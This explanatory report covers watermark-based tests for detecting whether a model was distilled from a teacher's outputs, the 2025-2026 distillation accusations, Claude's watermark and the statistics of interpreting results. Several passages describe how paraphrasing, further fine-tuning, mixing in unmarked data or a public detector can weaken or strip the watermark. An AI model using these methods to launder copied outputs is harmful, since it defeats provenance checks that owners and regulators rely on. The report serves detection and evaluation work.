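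The teacher followed the constant-question instruction in 91% of its answers. The Gemma students showed the habit in 81% of theirs, the OLMo students in 74% and the Qwen students in 41%. Students trained on ordinary answers showed it in less than 2%. All the students were trained with low-rank fine-tuning at rank 16, the setting at which Watermark Basins caught only 16% of students. Students may therefore pick up a habit more easily than a token pattern, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to compare directly.

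The weaker habits also transferred. The teacher asked the occasional question in 18% of its answers overall, the Gemma and Qwen students in about 16%, and the OLMo students in 32%. The advice habit appeared in 7% to 12% of the students' answers, four to eight times as often as in students trained on ordinary answers. In a study with 20 lab members, average ratings of conversations with and without the habits differed by at most 0.2 points on a five-point scale.

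In their paraphrasing test, Yang and colleagues reworded the users' prompts, gave the new prompts to the teacher, and trained students on its answers. They did not test rewording the answers, which is what destroys a token watermark, and leave that to future work.

Even rewording the prompts lowered the teacher's rate for the constant question from 91% to 60%, so it kept about 66% of the habit. The headline retention figures, from 21% to 112%, divide the share the students kept by the share the teacher kept. The 112% is for OLMo with the constant question, where the students kept about 74% of their usual rate (1.12 × 0.66). The 21% is for the occasional question, where the teacher kept 67% and the students only about 14%. Results also varied a lot between training runs. Three Gemma students that differed only in their random seed included the constant question in 34%, 52% and 58% of their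 answers.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a developer who knows about the habit can remove it. The habit is also weaker evidence than a keyed pattern, because many chatbots end their answers with a question and the tester has no secret key to rule out coincidence.

### Compression and reinforcement learning

Developers often compress a finished model to make it cheaper to run, either by storing its weights less precisely or by setting some of them to zero (pruning). Chang and colleagues did both to 100 students. With 8-bit weights, Watermark Basins caught 99% of the students with a three-token window at a 1% false-positive rate, and the students' accuracy on GSM8K stayed at about 70%. With 10% of the weights pruned, it caught 94%, and accuracy was 77%.

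Harsher compression made the trace harder to detect and the student less accurate. One 4-bit method cut detection to 25% and accuracy to 45%, and another cut detection to 79% and accuracy to 41%. Good 4-bit methods usually reduce accuracy much less than this, so they might affect the trace differently.

Chang and colleagues attribute the watermark's survival to the direction in which compression moved the weights. Compressing the student to 8 bits moved its weights a distance of 14, but only 0.0001 to 0.0002 along the watermark direction. A random step of the same length would typically move a similarly small distance, about 0.0003, along any given direction, because the student has about three billion weights. Mild compression probably leaves the watermark intact because the changes it makes to the weights are unrelated to the watermark.

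The trace also remained detectable after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of giving it texts to imitate. Chang and colleagues used it to train students further on maths, logic puzzles or following instructions, and Watermark Basins still detected the trace in all of them at a 5% false-positive rate. But the groups contained only 10 to 20 students, and the training was light. It moved the weights by at most 0.25, compared with 2.7 to 4.8 for further supervised training, and changed average GSM8K accuracy by less than three points. A longer run could weaken the trace more.

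### Further supervised training

In 2024, Sander and colleagues further fine-tuned a student model on human-written conversations after fine-tuning it on data that was 10% watermarked. The average p-value in the open-weight, unsupervised test rose from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸. Those values correspond to about 7.9 and 5.6 standard deviations, so the signal shrank by roughly 30%. In principle, scoring twice as many tokens would make up for that if the tester could find enough new windows.

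The 2026 results look much worse for text-only testing. Chang and colleagues further trained their student models on unmarked text, either 1,900 reasoning traces about code and science or 1,206 maths traces in eight languages. The table shows detection with a one-token window at a 5% false-positive rate.

| Further training | Watermark Basins | 2024 text-only test | Open-weight test, distillation traces | Change in GSM8K accuracy |
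|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and science | 3% | 39% | 92% | +4.8 points |
| Maths in eight languages | 33% | 63% | 99% | +7.0 points |

The Watermark Basins test detected every such student before the extra training, but did no better than chance after training on the code and science traces. The older test did better, perhaps because it uses only windows from the teacher's text and so ignores many other changes in how the student writes. With a three-token window, that advantage disappeared, and neither test detected more than 21% of the students.

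The open-weight column suggests that the watermark stays in the weights after it has faded from the text, as the main part of the paper concludes, but the appendix qualifies this conclusion. In the open-weight test, Chang and colleagues fed each student the same traces it had learned from during distillation. A student that has memorised those traces will predict the teacher's marked tokens when it reads them again, whether or not it still favours such tokens elsewhere. When they ran the test on other prompts, detection fell by 41 to 87 percentage points.

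Further training seems to leave the student's memory of particular passages largely intact, but a tester needs open weights and the right logs to find it. The student's general preference for certain tokens after certain windows does fade. This preference shows up in new text, and a text-only test depends on it. It doesn't always disappear completely. The 2024 test used teacher text that the student had never seen and still reached a p-value of 10⁻⁸ after the second fine-tuning, though that student had learned from more marked examples than Chang and colleagues' students, and training could change all its weights.

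## What would a test result prove in a dispute over copying?

A strong positive result is evidence that the suspect model learned from text marked with the teacher's key. It doesn't show how the developer got that text, which the parties often dispute. A negative result proves little, because the tests miss many student models, especially when the test questions cover a different subject from the training data.

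### The accusations of 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, OpenAI said it was reviewing "indications that DeepSeek may have inappropriately distilled our models", according to Axios' *OpenAI says DeepSeek may have "inappropriately" used its models' output* (2025). OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers from using its outputs to build competing models. The previous August, OpenAI and Microsoft had blocked some accounts that they later believed were linked to DeepSeek, but neither company gave details of its evidence, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Alleges DeepSeek Used Its Models for AI Training* (2025).

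The US House Select Committee on the CCP found it "highly likely" in its report *DeepSeek Unmasked* that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation. Some of its evidence was "reasoning structures and phrase patterns" in DeepSeek's R1 model that matched the behaviour of OpenAI's models, as quoted by CTech. This is weak evidence, because a model can pick up ChatGPT's habits from web pages, and nobody can calculate how often a model that wasn't distilled from OpenAI's would show them.

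Anthropic gave much more detail in February 2026, when *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of making over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic linked the accounts to the three developers through IP addresses, request metadata, infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies. Some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic also says MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

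In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (8 September 2026), three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models. For DeepSeek and Moonshot, the agencies list the teacher models and the abilities copied, but don't explain how they know. The DeepSeek list also seems inconsistent with its own dates, because it covers late 2024 to mid-2025 but includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025.

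China's Foreign Ministry urged the US to "refrain from making unfounded accusations or smears" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). According to the state newspaper *Global Times*, the Commerce Ministry also called the allegations groundless, but added that distillation is a common and neutral practice that American companies use too (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). A watermark test could help settle whether the copying happened, but not whether distillation is acceptable.

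No party appears to have published a watermark test of a suspect model. Anthropic couldn't have run one in February, because Claude's text had no watermark yet. All three developers have released models with open weights, so Anthropic might have used the 2024 membership inference test, which needs only those weights and logged outputs. Its announcement doesn't report such a test. Anthropic's evidence is mainly about who collected Claude's outputs, and testing a suspect model would help show whether its developer trained on them.

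### Claude's watermark and the EU code

Claude models launched since 2 August 2026 mark their text with a version of SynthID-Text, which Google has used for Gemini since 2024, according to Every's *How Claude's Text Watermarks Work*. Anthropic says in *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) that it watermarks text to comply with the EU AI Act, under a code of practice on AI-generated content with around 190 signatories. It applies the watermark worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit it by region. Anthropic does not mention distillation in this explanation.

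The watermark could still help in a distillation dispute. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, it covers Claude's API and the versions sold through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so a developer can't avoid it by buying access through one of these cloud providers. Anthropic has also added it to older models, but for six of them, including Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, it may be unreliable if the user changes the temperature or related sampling settings. A developer who changes those settings might collect poorly marked text without meaning to.

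Code is another weak point. Anthropic says code generally carries less of the watermark, but also that coding was one of the main abilities Moonshot and MiniMax were trying to copy.

Anthropic's detector is in private preview. Regulators, law enforcement, journalists, independent researchers and some other groups can apply to use it, as can selected companies that need to check their own Claude outputs. Wider access would still allow only a weak test of a suspect model, because the detector just checks whether a piece of text carries the watermark. The 2024 method improved on running an ordinary detector on the model's answers. The better tests need Anthropic to provide either scores for individual tokens or new teacher text generated under decoy keys.

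A company that doesn't watermark its text can't use any of these tests. As of August 2026, OpenAI's watermarking focused on images and audio rather than text, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection*. The EU gave providers until 2 December to make older models comply with its rules. Google has released SynthID-Text as a tool that works with any language model, according to Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text*, but a tester would still need Gemini's own key to check for Gemini's watermark.

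### What a positive result supports

The null hypothesis in the Watermark Basins test is that the suspect's answers on the chosen subject contain no information about the teacher's key. Chang and colleagues argue that the key can influence those answers only through marked training text, so rejecting the null hypothesis shows that the suspect learned from such text.

The suspect model's developer might never have used the teacher. The marked text could have come from web pages, a public dataset, or a contractor who used Claude to write examples that were supposed to be human work. It could also be a translation of something a person wrote, since Anthropic confirms that Claude's translations carry the watermark. The suspect might have learned the watermark from another student's outputs. Other people may also be able to imitate a watermark, so the marked text might not have come from the teacher.

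The watermark doesn't help to choose between these explanations, because it contains no information about the user, organisation or conversation. If the suspect's weights are open and the teacher's owner has logged the outputs sent to a group of suspicious accounts, the owner can run the membership inference test on those outputs. General exposure to the teacher's writing should make the suspect better at predicting logged and new answers alike, so much better predictions of the logged answers would suggest that it was trained on them. Even then, the account holder might have published the outputs or sold them to the developer.

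The strength of the trace also suggests how much marked text the model was trained on. In the experiments without logs, text-only tests needed at least a tenth of the fine-tuning data to be marked, and often much more. A positive result from such a test would therefore suggest that the model was trained on more than a few stray web pages of marked text. But those experiments involved fine-tuning, so they don't show how much marked text would have the same effect in pretraining, the initial training on a huge body of text.

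Incidental exposure will probably become a bigger problem. In *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here's what you need to know*, Bergmann (2026) expects text watermarks to become widespread. If Claude, Gemini and other chatbots watermark most of what they write, much new web text will carry one of their watermarks, and most models trained on that text will have learned from some of it. The null hypothesis that a suspect model never learned from text marked with the key would then be false for most new models. A sensitive enough test would flag all of those models, whether or not anyone had copied deliberately.

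Testers would then have to check whether the suspect model's trace is much stronger than the traces in other models trained on web text from the same period. Clean models for comparison would also be harder to find. If the clean models used in Watermark Basins carried traces of the key, the step that removes their main directions of variation might also remove part of the signal.

An owner could avoid some of this trouble by using a separate key to watermark outputs for accounts it suspects of distillation. Ordinary web text would rarely carry that watermark, so a positive result would suggest that the model was trained on outputs from those accounts. Anthropic hasn't described doing this.

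A test result would not prove that the training was unlawful. The US agencies call distillation a legitimate technique, but say that the Chinese companies violated American companies' terms of use. Lawyers at Winston & Strawn thought a contract claim more promising for OpenAI than claims based on patents or secret data (*Is AI Distillation by DeepSeek IP Theft?*, 2025). A contract normally binds only those who agreed to it, so a developer who found marked text on the web may have broken no agreement with the teacher model's owner. A contract claim would therefore still depend heavily on account records.

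### How likely is a flagged suspect to be a student?

The probability that the suspect is a student depends partly on how likely that was before the test, so a p-value of 0.01 does not mean the probability is 99%.

Suppose an owner tests 1,000 models, 10 of which are students. With a three-token window, Watermark Basins caught 65% of students at a 1% false-positive rate and 45% at 0.1%. If it performs equally well here, the stricter threshold makes a large difference:

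| False-positive rate | Students flagged | Clean models flagged | Flagged models that are students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.5 | 9.9 | 40% |
| 0.1% | 4.5 | 1.0 | 82% |

Now suppose account records have narrowed the suspects to a group of models, half of which are students. Over 98% of the flagged models would be students, even at the 1% threshold. The same test result is therefore much stronger evidence against a company already linked to suspicious accounts than against one the owner picked from a list of popular models.

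Running many tests also raises the chance of a false alarm. An owner who tests six models on five subjects with two keys runs 60 tests. At a threshold of 0.01, if all the models are clean and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here the threshold becomes 0.01/60, or about 0.00017. The correction works even if the tests are related, but it means Watermark Basins needs more computation. No result from the 1,000-key version could meet the new threshold, so the owner would need about 6,000 keys, which would take roughly 2,700 GPU-hours to prepare.

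The correction for multiple tests works only if the owner counts every test, including those that found nothing. The accused company can't see tests that the owner ran in private, so the result is more credible if the owner records the suspects, keys, subjects and threshold before testing.

### Who can check the result?

An outside examiner needs the secret key, or a trusted procedure for using it. Owners have good reason to keep the key private, because anyone who has it can see which token choices carry the watermark and edit the text accordingly.

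*Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander et al., 2026) proposes watermarking the teacher's outputs with two keys, as in TextSeal. The owner releases a detector for one key and keeps the other private. In untouched text, the scores under the two keys should be about equal. If someone uses the public detector to change a text's score, the public score moves away from the private one, and the owner can test for the difference.

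To get a p-value for that difference, the owner subtracts the private score from the public score at each token. In untouched text, each result is as likely to be positive as negative. The owner therefore flips the signs at random many times and counts how often the total is at least as extreme as the original total.

They also found that keeping the detector secret protects a watermark from removal less than is usually argued. Ordinary rewording already removes the watermark with little damage to the text, and a public detector helped only when the attacker wanted to change very few words.

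Milis and colleagues tested their method on texts but not on models trained on those texts. If it also worked on such models, an examiner could test a suspect model with the public key alone, but only half the tokens would carry that key's pattern. The average excess per token would roughly halve, so the examiner would need about four times as many tokens to reach the same number of standard deviations. Before training on the text, a developer could also use the public detector to check whether paraphrasing had removed the mark.

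A court could instead appoint an expert to use the full key in confidence. The expert should first check that the teacher used that key. Otherwise, the owner could try a million random keys after seeing the suspect's answers and pick the best, which would be expected to give a p-value of about one in a million by chance. The expert could rule this out by running the ordinary detector on old teacher outputs that a third party had kept. The expert should also try the key on models known not to have been trained on the teacher's outputs.

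### Why a negative result does not clear a suspect

Watermark Basins tests one subject at a time. Chang and colleagues took 100 student models trained on reasoning traces for OpenR1-Math, a collection of maths problems, and tested them on five sets of questions, rebuilding both detectors for each set. The table shows the share of students flagged at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Test questions | Watermark Basins, 1-token window | Watermark Basins, 3-token window | 2024 text-only test, 1-token window | 2024 text-only test, 3-token window |
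|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenR1-Math | 100% | 83% | 49% | 12% |
| MATH | 74% | 38% | 49% | 7% |
| GSM8K | 14% | 10% | 13% | 3% |
| Code | 5% | 4% | 19% | 2% |
| Chat | 1% | 1% | 4% | 4% |

Knowing the general subject isn't enough. GSM8K is also a set of maths problems, yet Watermark Basins caught only a tenth of the students with a three-token window. The system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each question, probably matters too. None of these tests used the system prompt from the students' training, but another experiment did, and the detector caught 99% of similar students on OpenR1-Math.

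A negative result is stronger evidence against copying when the test has a higher detection rate. If a suspect had a 50% chance of being a student before the test, a negative result on OpenR1-Math with a three-token window would lower that to about 15%, while a negative result on code would lower it only to 49%. These figures assume that the student was trained entirely on marked text and that its developer did nothing afterwards to hide it. Mixing in unmarked data, paraphrasing or further training can reduce detection to chance. The developer may also have collected the outputs before the teacher had a watermark.

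An owner can estimate the detection rate for a particular case by training student models the way they believe the suspect model's developer did, then counting how many the test detects. Account logs help because they show which subjects the suspicious accounts asked about.

The 2024 test had a similar weakness with languages. Sander and colleagues found a weaker trace when the test text was in a different language from the marked training text. Their answer was to test several languages and combine the p-values with Fisher's method:

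X = −2(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_m).

If the suspect model never learned from marked text and the m tests are independent, X follows a chi-squared distribution with 2m degrees of freedom, which gives a single p-value. Three tests that each have a p-value of 0.05 give a combined p-value of about 0.006, so several weak results can add up to fairly strong evidence.

Fisher's method works less well than the Bonferroni correction when only one of several tests gives a low p-value. With one p-value of 0.001 and four of 0.5, Fisher's method gives a combined p-value of 0.036, while the Bonferroni correction gives 0.005. Watermark Basins found most of its signal in the subject the student models had learned, so the Bonferroni correction may often suit its tests better. The tester has to choose the method before seeing the results.

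The tests also have to be independent for Fisher's formula to hold. If the same combination of window and token turns up in several languages or subjects, the tester should score it only once across all of them. Watermark Basins ranks the same 1,000 keys in every subject, so an unusual key could affect all the results at once. It would be safer to add up each key's scores across the subjects and rank the totals once.
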